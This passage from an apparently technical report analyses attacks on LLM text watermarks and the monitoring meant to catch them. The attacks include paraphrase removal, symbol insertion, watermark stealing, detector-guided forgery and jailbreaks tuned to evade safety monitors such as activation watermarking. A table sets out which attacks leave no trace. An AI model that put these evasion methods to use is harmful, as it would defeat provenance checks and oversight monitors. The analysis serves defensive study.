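4. The detector rarely flags text that someone wrote without the key.

The attacker makes a random change, keeps it if the quality holds, undoes it otherwise, and repeats. After enough steps, the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers and hardly depends on where it started. The detector will rarely flag such text, by the fourth premise. The attacker doesn't need the key or the design of the watermark. The paper argues that checking an answer is easier than writing one, so the attacker's model can be weaker than the one that wrote the text.

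One objection to the first premise is that a checker makes mistakes, and the attack gives it many chances to make them. If each accepted change has a 0.5% chance of introducing an error that the checker misses, a text has a 63% chance of containing at least one after 200 changes. Quality is also hard to check in exactly the cases where an answer is valuable. A model can more easily tell whether an essay reads well than whether its account of a court case is right.

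The second and third premises seem reasonable for an essay, which people can write in many ways, but less so for a proof or a program, where almost every small change breaks something and two good answers may have no chain of good answers between them. Even for an essay, nobody has shown that the number of steps is always practical. The theorem also guarantees only some good answer to the same prompt, so someone who wants to keep a particular essay's argument and examples has to stop early, when more of the mark may remain.

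The results from *MarkSec* suggest that these objections matter in practice. Its RW attack searches through small rewrites in much this way, but it removed the mark and passed the quality check on only about half as many passages as a single request to rewrite the passage did. The single request also takes less computation and has no theorem behind it. The theorem for the search concerns what is possible in principle.

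Ai and He obtain a more hopeful result by restricting the attacker, who may change the words in any way but must keep the meaning. They prove how well the best distortion-free watermark could then do. If α is the highest false positive rate that the provider accepts, the share of marked texts that the detector misses is at least

sum over all meanings of (probability of that meaning − α), counting only the positive terms

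Suppose a model's answers to a prompt could have 50 equally likely meanings, and α is 1%. The detector must then miss at least 50 × (2% − 1%) = 50% of the marked answers. With 100 or more equally likely meanings, the minimum is zero. If only one meaning is possible, as with a factual question, the detector must miss at least 99%. So a mark can survive every paraphrase only if the model has a real choice of what to say, as well as how to say it.

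### The removal tools of August 2026

Within days of Anthropic announcing that it was marking Claude's text, developers began offering tools to remove the mark. The best known is Watermarks Remover, an open-source program by Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris. It had more than 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by 13 August, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), and more than 14,000 by 19 August. The star count reflects interest in the program and doesn't measure whether it works.

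SC Media reports that the tools often stripped metadata and hidden characters. This doesn't affect a mark in the choice of words, which survives copying into a plain text file. Rewriting could remove the mark, but Meyer and some other developers admitted at the time that their rewriting features didn't work yet. Six days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*, described Meyer's program as also rewriting the text, with no guarantee that this would remove the mark.

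Nobody outside Anthropic could check these claims, because the company hadn't released its detection methods. Running the cleaned text through an ordinary AI detector would have revealed nothing about the watermark, since such detectors measure how machine-like the style is. The developers could have tested their programs on a replica built from Google's published SynthID-Text code. A program that failed on the replica would probably fail on Claude's watermark too, but success would be weaker evidence because Anthropic's version may differ.

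Providers of AI tools that rewrite text to remove watermarks may themselves have to mark the regenerated text under EU rules, according to a comment to Business Insider reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026).

### Whom a removable mark still catches

A month before the EU's marking duty took effect, Goedecke (2026) wrote in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that even a fairly weak model without a watermark can remove the mark by paraphrasing. He also expected a free public detector, which would let anyone keep changing a text until the detector no longer flagged it. He thought the law's requirement that marks be interoperable would force providers to reveal what keeps the marks secure.

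He is right about paraphrasing. Anthropic accepts, in documentation quoted by the United Nations University (UNU), that the mark may not survive heavy editing, paraphrase, translation or mixing with other writing. His other two points are weaker, because Anthropic and OpenAI have so far restricted their detectors to approved users, and providers can publish or even share a watermark's design without revealing their keys.

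Calling removal "trivial" also ignores what rewriting does to the text. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka agrees that another model can remove Claude's mark, but notes that the text may get worse, because whoever removes the mark doesn't know which words carry it and has to change many of them. Someone who pays for Claude because it writes well may not want a weaker model to redo its sentences. In the tests by Li and colleagues, though, most passages still got an acceptable grade after a plain rewrite, so the loss of quality will often be small.

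Defenders of watermarks reply that most people won't bother to rewrite the text. A student in a hurry, a company filling a website with generated articles, or someone posting a model's answer as a product review may paste it as it is. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* explains that light edits leave some of the keyed choices in place, and only a full rewrite replaces them. By the earlier arithmetic, a 400-token passage with 70% green tokens and a four-token context still scores z = 4.7 after someone changes one token in ten at random. A 200-token passage scores 3.3, which is enough for a threshold set at 1% but not for the stricter z > 4.

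Rewriting text with a second model may also add that model's watermark. If the second model is ChatGPT with its watermark on, the text may lose Claude's mark and gain OpenAI's, and a checker with access to both detectors could still learn that a model wrote it. To avoid this, the rewriter needs a model that adds no mark, such as an open model, where whoever runs it also controls the sampler.

The two sides disagree more about how people will use marked text than about the watermark itself. Every test in this section starts with someone who has already decided to rewrite the text, and none measures how many users would. If 90% of marked passages circulate unchanged and the detector finds 80% of those, it catches 72% of the total even if rewriting always removes the mark. The detector would then catch none of the people who most want to deceive if they all rewrite their text.

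## Measuring what behavioural monitoring can see

Behavioural monitoring means watching a deployed model's inputs, outputs, refusals, tool calls and usage patterns for signs of attack. A provider can monitor only its own service, so it has no record of a student pasting an answer into another company's model. Other attacks need unusual requests, thousands of answers or repeated use of the detector, and all of these leave records.

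No published study appears to measure how often a monitor catches attacks on a text watermark. *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* assumes that providers detect and block abuse, so it limits the number of queries its attackers can make. Pang and colleagues recommend anomaly detection, query limits and identity checks, but tested only query limits. Most claims about which attacks a provider would notice are therefore inferences from how the attacks work.

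### Requests and output formats

A request to put a symbol, such as an asterisk, after every word is easy to notice because the user has to ask for it and the answer looks strange. If every word is one token, asterisks make up half of the answer's tokens. No single token comes close to that share in ordinary prose, so counting how often each token appears would reveal the pattern. Counting misspelled words would similarly reveal a request to swap letters.

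Neither count shows what the user intends. People ask for emoji in social media posts, and plain-text tables separate cells with vertical bars. Someone who copies such a table into a spreadsheet deletes the bars and may weaken the watermark without meaning to.

Requests for predictable text are harder to distinguish from normal use, because filling in forms and quoting laws are everyday tasks. A forger who plans to change a few words in a watermarked passage only needs to request an ordinary paragraph on the right subject, and makes the damaging edit after the text has left the service.

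The provider also receives the documents its model reads and can scan them for planted instructions, as the probes in Anthropic's injection tests do. A scan can find an instruction but may not reveal its purpose, because a conference organiser's hidden text looks much like an attacker's.

When someone rewrites an LLM-generated passage with another company's model, that company has a record of the request. But it can't tell whether the passage was watermarked, because it lacks the original provider's key. If the person runs an open model on their own computer, no company has a record of the rewrite.

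### Scoring answers as the model serves them

A provider could run its detector on every answer before sending it and treat a low score as a sign that the user has weakened the watermark. This would miss the symbol attack and flag many innocent users.

Suppose an answer has 400 words of one token each, and a red-green watermark makes 70% of them green. It would normally score z = 8. The user asks for an asterisk after each word, which adds 400 predictable tokens, about half of them green by chance. The answer the provider sends has 480 green tokens out of 800, so

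z = (480 − 400) / sqrt(800 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.66

which is well above a threshold of 4. The score falls to about zero only when the user deletes the asterisks, and the provider can't observe that step.

Factual answers and code can score much lower because predictable words carry little of the watermark. In a sample paragraph from Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), only 8 of the 55 words could easily have been different. In the marked version, seven of those eight match the key. Unmarked text would match at least seven about 3.5% of the time, so a test with a 1% false positive rate would miss this paragraph even though it was marked correctly.

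The provider can improve on the plain score because, unlike an outside checker, it has the exact probability of every token the model generates. It can use these probabilities to calculate how strong the watermark in each answer should be.

For example, a 200-token answer in which every token is a choice between two equally likely words should have a total score of about 300 under Gumbel-max sampling. If only 20 tokens in a second answer were such choices and the other 180 were certain, the expected total would be 210. An actual total of 208 would be normal for the second answer but nearly six standard deviations too low for the first. Comparing actual and expected scores could therefore reveal a fault, such as a server running with the wrong key, but not a user who had forced the model to write predictable text, because that would lower both scores.

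The provider could also delete repeated symbols from an answer and score it again. In the asterisk example, the drop from 5.66 to about zero would show that the watermark depends on symbols the user can easily remove. But the same check would flag many tables, and the provider would have to guess which changes a user might reverse.

### Refusals and tool calls on fixed prompts

A provider can regularly send its model a fixed set of test prompts and record which ones it refuses and which tools it calls. These tests can detect a change in the model, the sampler or the key, such as a new key that weakens refusals. They won't detect a particular user attacking the watermark, because one user's requests don't change the model that everyone else uses.

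Small changes take many samples to detect. Suppose the model complies with 2% of harmful test requests under the old key, and the provider wants to notice a rise to 3% under a new one. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of samples needed under each key is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97] / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

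or 7,600 in total. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power.

By the same formula, detecting a rise from 2% to 15% would take only about 70 samples per key. Detecting changes in rare failures takes far more. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.07% of the time in the Gray Swan test. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 34,000 samples per key, nearly five times the number of runs in the whole test.

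The samples must also be independent. Running 38 prompts a hundred times each gives 3,800 answers, but the result depends heavily on those 38 prompts. Repeating the comparison also makes false alarms more likely. A provider that changed its key monthly and tested each new key at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing at the 0.1% level would reduce this to about 1%, but would take about 8,300 samples per key.

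The provider should also compare the two sets of answers prompt by prompt, as Lasso Security did with marked and unmarked runs.

### Query volume

According to *SoK* (2025), attacks that remove or forge watermarks require either a lot of computing power for extra training or many queries. The provider can observe only the queries.

Some attacks produce very unusual traffic. Layer inflation and averaging over many keys both request the next token of the same sentence repeatedly, which few ordinary users would do. Pang and colleagues needed about 13 requests per token against a sampling-based watermark, or 2,600 for a 200-token passage. Where a provider offers token probabilities, attacks that need them also leave a record of requesting them.

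Watermark stealing is much less conspicuous. If an attacker spread 30,000 ordinary requests over 100 accounts and 30 days, each account would make ten a day. Three of the five stealing methods that Li and colleagues compared need no live queries. They learn from a collection of texts, which could in principle include answers other people have published.

Limiting queries can still help, and some measurements support this. Pang and colleagues repeated ETH's stealing attack on a red-green list watermark, using only 2.2 million tokens of the model's output. Their forgeries succeeded 91% of the time when the provider used one key, 13% with three keys, and almost never with more than seven. The original ETH attack had done far better against four keys, but it used up to 11 times as much text, which probably explains much of the difference. In another test with three keys, success fell substantially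 as the attacker's allowance shrank.

These experiments measured the effect of restricting an attacker but did not measure the chance of noticing one. Extra keys also helped the averaging attack, whose success rate rose from 36% with three keys to more than 97% with more than seven.

Not every attempt to learn a key needs many queries. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for estimating the secret key of one distortion-free scheme from only a few samples. The paper doesn't show that the method would work on SynthID-Text, but if a similar method did, the attacker's traffic would look like any other user's.

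Giving each user a separate key might make forgeries traceable. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) shows that someone with access to the detector can then link a text to the user whose key produced it, even though the watermark encodes no identity. If a forger had learned the pattern from their own account, the forged text could therefore be linked to that account.

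Linking watermark keys to users would also expose ordinary users. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas want governance to limit both access to detectors and how closely providers tie keys to users. Giving each user a separate key would also make short texts harder to check. With a million keys, keeping the total false positive rate at 1% requires a z-score of about 5.6. A text with 70% green tokens needs about 200 tokens on average to reach that score, up from 34 with a single key.

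### Detector logs

Anthropic's detector has a limited set of approved users, so its logs should be fairly easy to review. A public detector would receive far more queries from people the provider doesn't know.

Someone checking an essay usually submits it to a detector once. Pang and colleagues found that an attacker guided by a red-green detector's scores made an average of 2.4 queries per token to remove a watermark and 3.0 to forge one, or about 480 and 590 queries for a 200-token passage. A provider that kept the submitted texts could find such a long series of near-duplicates. A writer who checks an essay after every revision also leaves a series of similar texts, though probably a much shorter one.

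Reviewing logs matters most for removal, because adding noise to the scores already works well against forgery. In the same study, noise reduced the success rate of forgeries from 98% to zero, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%. Noise was less effective against removal, because an attacker who gets no useful feedback chooses among the model's likely tokens almost at random, and that alone can weaken the watermark.

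Oblivious detection, as in *VOW*, would prevent the provider from comparing texts, but the provider would still know which account sent a request, when it arrived and how many context-token pairs it contained.

An honest user checks a text by sending all its pairs in one batch. In *VOW*'s forgery test, the attacker sent one pair at a time and waited to learn whether it was green before choosing the next word. All 1,000 forgeries passed a detector with a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The attack should be easy to notice, though, because forging a text with 300 pairs took about 450 requests, while an honest check of that text would take one.

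#### Earlier tests on signals and images

Researchers have measured this kind of monitoring for other media. In *Are you threatening me?* (2014), Barni, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues proposed a second detector that examines the queries sent to the watermark detector. One version looks for many queries close to the detection threshold. Another looks for a line search, in which an attacker blends a marked image with an unmarked one in different proportions to find where the watermark detector's answer changes. The blends all lie on a straight line between the two originals, which unrelated images would almost never do.

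*Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* (Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, 2017) tested detection methods against attackers who hid a line search among innocent-looking queries. In simulations with 400 numbers per signal, the methods could detect three attack queries in a batch of 300.

The results on real images were less clear. Tondi and colleagues measured how far the monitor's scores for attacks differed from its scores for innocent batches, but did not report a detection rate. For one method, that difference shrank by about two thirds as the batch size grew from 12 to 24 queries.

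The line test doesn't carry over to text, because two essays can't be blended in a 60:40 ratio. Looking for scores near the threshold might work. Unedited 400-token texts average 8 if marked and 0 if unmarked, so with a threshold of 4, only about one in a thousand would score between 3 and 5. An attacker who gradually moves a text across the threshold will produce many scores in that range. But short passages and lightly edited answers also fall there, and nobody has measured how often honest users submit them.

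### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and a monitor detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of innocent requests. Ten million requests would then include 100 attacks:

- The monitor flags 90 of the attacks.
- It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900 requests, or 99,999.
- Only 90 of the 100,089 alarms are correct, or about 0.09%.

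If a reviewer spent one minute on each alarm, finding those 90 attacks would take nearly 1,700 hours.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one in 110,000. To be 95% confident that a monitor meets this standard, the provider would need to run it on about 330,000 innocent requests without a false alarm. Calculated rates this low can be badly wrong, as *VOW* found for watermark detectors. A SelfHash detector with a nominal rate of 1 in 100,000 should have flagged about 10 of a million unmarked texts, but it flagged 136.

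Judging accounts instead of single requests can make attackers much easier to identify. An innocent user who makes 1,000 requests would trigger about ten alarms, while someone who makes 1,000 detectable attacks would trigger about 900. Flagging accounts with more than 100 alarms would easily separate the two if false alarms were independent. In practice, false alarms cluster, because a user who likes unusual formatting may trigger one with every request.

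Behavioural monitoring suits attacks that send many suspicious requests, such as layer inflation or repeated injection attempts. It does little against the symbol attack, which needs only one request, or against watermark stealing, in which each request looks normal.

### Activation watermarking

An attacker who has a copy of a monitor can test attacks against it privately and then send the provider only the requests they expect to pass. The monitor's detection rate on ordinary attacks therefore overstates how well it will do against this attacker. Many monitors are openly available models that always produce the same output for the same text, so an attacker can run an exact copy.

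In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) propose giving the monitor a secret key. To help the provider recognise harmful answers, their method puts a signal in the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally for each token) rather than in its text.

The key determines a random direction, w, in the space of possible activations. The provider trains the model further so that its activations point towards w when it writes a harmful answer and away from w when it writes a harmless one. A penalty discourages this training from changing the model's token probabilities. For each token, the monitor then measures the alignment between the activations h and the secret direction:

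c = (h · w) / (|h| × |w|)

This value, c, is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The monitor averages c over the answer, giving more weight to later tokens because harmful content usually becomes more explicit as an answer goes on. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set using harmless answers. The calculation needs no second model and adds almost no computation to generating an answer.

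Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. An attacker should therefore learn little about the provider's monitor from a copy with a different key.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and compared the method with three monitors that have no key. LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard are separate models that read the text, and ActProbe reads activations. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate. The third column covers four families of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model). The last column covers one of those families after the attacker tuned the prompts against a copy of the monitor or a close substitute.

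| Monitor | Secret key | Missed, ordinary jailbreaks | Missed, tuned jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | No | 64–90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | No | 39–88% | 79% |
| ActProbe | No | 33–86% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | Yes | 34–68% | 37% |

Against tuned attacks, activation watermarking missed fewer than half as many harmful answers as the next-best monitor. Tuning against several keys at once didn't help the attacker much. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate prompts got past four copies with different keys, and six of those also got past a fifth copy.

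But the 37% figure makes the method look stronger than it is, because the same family of jailbreaks got past it 68% of the time before any tuning. The two tests used different sets of prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an attacker is free to skip the tuning. The highest evasion rate in either test was 68% for activation watermarking and 88% to 93% for the other monitors, so the key still helps, though by less than the tuned results suggest.

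In another test, Aremu and colleagues gave the model secrets about 20 fictional people and assigned each person a separate direction. When an answer revealed a secret, the monitor identified the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. It also detected about 80% of disclosures at a false positive rate of 0.01%. At those rates, if one request in 100,000 were an attack, about 7% of alarms would be correct. But the test had only 11,900 innocent or unrelated prompts, so 0.01% corresponds to about one false alarm, and the true rate could be several times higher.

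The extra training slightly reduced the model's abilities. Its score on a programming benchmark fell from 82.3% to 80.1%, and its score on school mathematics from 76.6% to 74.9%. A language model decided which answers counted as harmful, so the harmfulness results depend on its judgement.

The experiments also assume that the attacker never learns the deployed monitor's verdict. A provider that used the monitor to block answers immediately would reveal it, so the results apply mainly to providers that review the verdicts afterwards.

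Aremu and colleagues tested harmful answers and leaked secrets, not attacks on text watermarks. A provider could try to train a separate direction for answers full of removable symbols, but this is untested. That direction wouldn't help against watermark stealing, where each answer is ordinary, or against rewriting done on another computer.

### Which attacks leave a trace

The table combines these signals with what each attack requires. "Visible" means the attack leaves a trace that ordinary use rarely leaves. "Partly visible" means innocent use often leaves the same trace, or only some versions of the attack leave it. The entries are inferences, not measured detection rates.

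| Attack | Request or document | Output format | Served-text score | Fixed test prompts | Query volume | Detector log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for symbols, then deleting them | Visible | Visible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Asking for predictable text | Partly visible | Partly visible | Partly visible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Planting an instruction that weakens the mark | Partly visible | Partly visible | Partly visible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
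| Ordinary injection helped by an unfavourable key | Partly visible | Partly visible | Invisible | Partly visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Exploiting the seed by trial and error | Partly visible | Partly visible | Invisible | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |
| Exploiting the seed with the key | Partly visible | Partly visible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Watermark stealing from ordinary answers | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Partly visible | Invisible |
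| Averaging over keys, or layer inflation | Partly visible | Partly visible | Invisible | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |
| Removing or forging a mark with detector feedback | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Partly visible | Visible |
| Changing a few words in a marked passage | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Rewriting with another model | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |

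## Checking whether a mark was forged

A company may find its watermark in a defamatory article that its own records don't explain. *DualGuard* (2025), which proposes a defence against forgery, points out that the company can't see what anyone did to the text after its release. The company therefore has to work from the article itself, and a high detection score doesn't show whether the mark is genuine, because forgers try to produce high scores.

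### Gaps in the forger's knowledge

A forger who learned the pattern from samples knows which tokens are green only for contexts that occurred in those samples. In any other context, the forger's model picks tokens without regard to colour. The provider's sampler has the key, so it favours green tokens in every context, however rare. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) turns this difference into a statistical test.

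Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step, and two 500-token passages each contain 300 green tokens. Both score z = 4.5, so the ordinary detector flags both. In the genuine passage, 60% of tokens are green after both common and rare contexts. In the forged one, 70% are green after common contexts and 50% after rare ones.

The null hypothesis is that the flagged text is genuine. The provider tests it as follows:

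1. Record each token's colour as 1 for green or 0 for red.
2. Give each token a familiarity score, based on how often it appears with its context in a large collection of ordinary text. This collection stands in for the forger's samples, which the provider doesn't have.
3. Compute S, the correlation between colour and familiarity.
4. Multiply S by the square root of the number of tokens, T.

If colour and familiarity are unrelated, the result follows a standard normal distribution. In the forged example, where half of the contexts count as familiar, S is 0.204 and the result is 4.6, a value that would almost never occur by chance.

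Real text needs a correction. Common word sequences are often predictable, so the watermark has little influence on them, and a genuine text therefore tends to have slightly fewer green tokens in familiar places. To measure this effect, the provider gives its own watermarked model the first 25 tokens of the suspect text and has it write a new continuation. The test then compares the two correlations:

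Z = (S of the suspect text − S of the new text) / sqrt(1/T + 1/T′)

where T′ is the length of the new text. If that text is also 500 tokens long and its correlation is zero, the example gives Z = 3.2. A 1% false positive rate requires 2.58.

A false positive here means calling a genuine text a forgery. With the target set at 1%, Gloaguen and colleagues measured rates between 0% and 1% on marked text from Llama 2. The rate also stayed within the target when they mixed in up to 20% human writing or paraphrased the text with DIPPER. The rate rose above the target when they replaced the new continuation with a fixed average from other marked text, so a provider can't easily skip running the model again.

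### How much text the test needs

The table gives the share of forgeries that the test detected at a 1% false positive rate. The forgers used either ETH's word-counting attack or a model trained on marked answers.

| Forgery method | Watermark's context | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting words | 1 token | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting words | 2 tokens | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
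| Counting words | 3 tokens | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Trained copy | 1 token | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained copy | 2 tokens | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The three-token watermark had a stronger bias than the others (δ = 4 instead of 2), so its row isn't directly comparable. In a separate experiment with other prompts, the test detected only 3% to 25% of forgeries at 200 tokens. A single short article that passes could therefore easily be a forgery.

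The provider can join several texts from one source, as Gloaguen and colleagues did to build their longer samples. Five 400-token articles from the same website would be enough in most of these settings. But the provider has to know that the articles share a source. If half of the joined text were genuine, the correlation would roughly halve, and the test would need about four times as much text.

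Forgers can't easily remove the trace by collecting more samples. Training a copy on nine times as much data lowered detection of 1,000-token forgeries only from 94% to 87%, at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. Using the provider's own model to write the forgeries didn't help much either. A forger might do better by choosing samples that fill the gaps in their knowledge of the watermark, or by writing mostly in stock phrases. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that forgers who learn adaptively may avoid the trace, and their experiments predate the Adaptive Stealing attack. The test fails if the forger has the key, because that forger has no such gaps.

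As with behavioural monitoring, most alarms will be false if forgeries are rare. If one flagged text in 1,000 is forged, and the test detects 93% of forgeries with a 1% false positive rate, only about 8.5% of the texts it classifies as forged are forgeries, and the provider would be wrongly disowning its own model's output in the rest.

### Forged SynthID-Text marks

Jovanović and colleagues ran the same analysis on 2,000 attempts to forge SynthID-Text by counting words. The false positive rate matched its target, and the test detected forgeries about as often as it did for red-green marks at the same total length. These forgeries averaged around 450 tokens, so a single one would often be too short to judge. Someone who posted 1,000 attempts on a website and got 40 past the detector would leave about 18,000 tokens to examine, far more than the test needed in any of the red-green settings.

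The study didn't test copies trained on SynthID-Text output, which may be the more serious threat. The results on other schemes are somewhat encouraging. For Gumbel-max sampling, the test caught 90% of forgeries by trained copies at 500 tokens, although its actual false positive rate was about 2%, not the intended 1%.

### A second key for forgers who use a detector

Forgers could also use a public detector to forge marks. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, the EU's Code of Practice commits signatories to a free public detection system, although text detectors are still limited to approved users.

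Milis and colleagues propose marking each token with one of two keys, chosen at random, and releasing a detector for only one of them. In genuine text, the two keys' total scores should be about equal. A forger who follows the public detector raises only the public key's score. To judge whether the imbalance is too large, the provider repeatedly swaps the two keys' scores at randomly chosen tokens and counts how often the new totals are at least as unbalanced as the original ones.

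The imbalance check works well against a forger who pushes the public score as high as possible. A more careful forger, who saw every token's public score and stopped at a moderate level, got 45% of texts past both the full watermark test and the check. The check also misses forgers who learn from samples, because those samples contain both keys' patterns equally. Such forgers succeeded on most texts when the context was two tokens long, but on at most 3% when it was three.

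*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) also uses several secret keys. Because the forger doesn't fully know them, the method can catch forgeries that a single-key test might miss.

### Small edits to genuine text

None of these tests is much use against someone who changes a few words in a marked passage. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example where edits turn praise into harsh criticism, while the share of green words falls only from 95% to 85%. The provider's sampler chose most of those words, so their colours give no sign of a forger with incomplete knowledge of which words are green.

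Gloaguen and colleagues left this attack out, partly because they doubt that there is a clear boundary between forged and edited text. Their test is also meant to pass edited text, since flagging every passage with a few changed words would mean treating everyone who tidies up a model's draft as a forger.

Finding the changed words is difficult with an ordinary mark. In a passage with 70% green tokens, about 50% of altered tokens are red, but so are 30% of untouched ones, so one red token is very weak evidence of an edit. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) studies when it is statistically possible to find the positions that still carry a mark. It notes that these positions may be scattered and that the signal varies between tokens.

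Watermarks designed for this purpose do better. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* mixes two signals into every token, one that survives edits and one that edits break. In *Anchor-ECC*, Poor and Goldsmith (2026) divide the text into blocks and add error-correcting codes so that a decoder can find the block that someone changed. They report finding about 99.7% of edited blocks, with a false alarm rate of up to 7.6%. If that rate applies to each block separately, an untouched text of 20 blocks would have up to a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Even perfect detection would show only that the text had changed, without distinguishing a corrected date from an inserted libel.

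### What provider logs could settle

A provider that kept every answer could find the original and compare it with the disputed text word by word to see exactly which name or claim someone had inserted. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) estimated that storing ChatGPT's output would take 5 terabytes a month, little more than a portable hard disk holds, and that one search would take 130 seconds on a laptop. Usage has grown a lot since then, but storage is still unlikely to be the main obstacle.

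*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) found that five rounds of paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of such a search to nearly 50%. Paraphrasing matters little here, because a forger who relies on the original mark must keep most of the original words. A more relevant weakness is that users can add text to the log, for example by asking the model to repeat it. The provider could recognise this only if it also kept the prompts.

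A provider that keeps prompts and answers to settle a few disputes has to store everyone's conversations, including medical questions and drafts of confidential letters. Even a search that returns only yes or no could reveal whether the model had written a particular sentence for somebody. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that parties to a lawsuit may request access to the database. The provider could store only a hash of each answer, which would reveal much less, but a hash can confirm only an exact copy and can't show what someone changed.

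The EU's Code leaves the choice to providers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes logging as an optional third method alongside metadata and watermarks, and PLMJ, another law firm, says logging suits text but isn't sufficient on its own. For disputed edits, a digital signature seems a better compromise because it can confirm an exact copy without a store of conversations, although only a log could show what the original said.

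### Watermarks as court evidence

In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (July 2026), Tamim and Khan assessed three watermarks against standards for evidence drawn from a US government guide to digital forensics and from the Daubert criteria, which US federal judges use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. The criteria are whether a method is testable, has passed peer review, has a known error rate, is governed by standards and is generally accepted.

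Tamim and Khan turned these sources into twelve criteria, including repeatability, robustness, known error rate and independence, each worth up to 5 points. A method needs 40 of the 60 points to count as "conditionally forensic ready". It must also have documented error rates, repeatable results, and a detection score that rises after an attack less than 20% of the time.

The researchers generated 30 marked texts per method, each 50 tokens long, and had a small language model paraphrase them repeatedly. They kept only paraphrases that stayed close to the original meaning.

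| | Red-green list | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts found before any attack | 9 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the mark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |
| Points out of 60 | 37 | 40 | 35 |
| Verdict | Not ready | Conditionally ready | Not ready |

All three methods passed the gates. Tamim and Khan judged each one testable and peer-reviewed under the Daubert criteria, but found that it lacked a stable error rate and controlling standards and was accepted only among researchers. They conclude that none of the three, as tested, meets the standard courts require. They also admit that the points can mislead, since Unigram scored 40 even though it missed more marked texts than either of the others.

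The detectors missed marks largely because the passages were short. A 50-token text with 70% green tokens scores z = 2.8 on average, well below the threshold of 4 that the study used for the red-green list and Unigram. According to Wilson Sonsini, the EU's Code exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking, so the study tested passages that providers don't have to mark.

SynthID-Text's low score is partly due to an odd choice of scale. Tamim and Khan gave it no points for quantifiability because moving the threshold by 10% changed 93.6% of verdicts. But unmarked text averages 0.5 on this detector, and the useful variation lies within a few hundredths of that. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 would flag nearly everything, including human writing, while raising it to 0.55 would flag very little. Full marks for quantifiability would have brought SynthID-Text to 40 points. Tamim and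 Khan also tested an open-source version of the watermark, not Google's service.

The paraphrase results matter less in court than Tamim and Khan suggest. They imagine a defence lawyer who rewords the prosecution's text and shows that the mark has gone, but this doesn't prove that the original text was never marked. Paraphrasing explains why a detector misses guilty people, but a court weighing a positive result needs to know how often the detector flags text it shouldn't.

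Their conclusion on that question still holds, but for a different reason. Finding no false alarms in 237 texts is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.6%, hundreds of times the 3 in 100,000 that theory predicts for z > 4. SynthID-Text's 5.4% is a bad result, even if short passages and a loose threshold explain some of it. Error rates measured in one setting also may not hold in another. *TextSeal* reports that SynthID-Text's Bayesian detector got sharply worse on unfamiliar kinds of text and needed retraining for each new use.

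### Three claims a positive result might support

The easiest claim to support is that the model took part. A score of z = 5.66 means that unmarked text would score at least as high about 8 times in a billion. This isn't the probability that the model wasn't involved, because it doesn't account for forgery. Another model might also have picked up the mark from training on marked answers, as in *DITTO*, and a company could train a model this way without meaning to deceive anyone. The same score should therefore carry less weight for an anonymous article that damages the provider than for an ordinary essay that nobody had a reason to forge.

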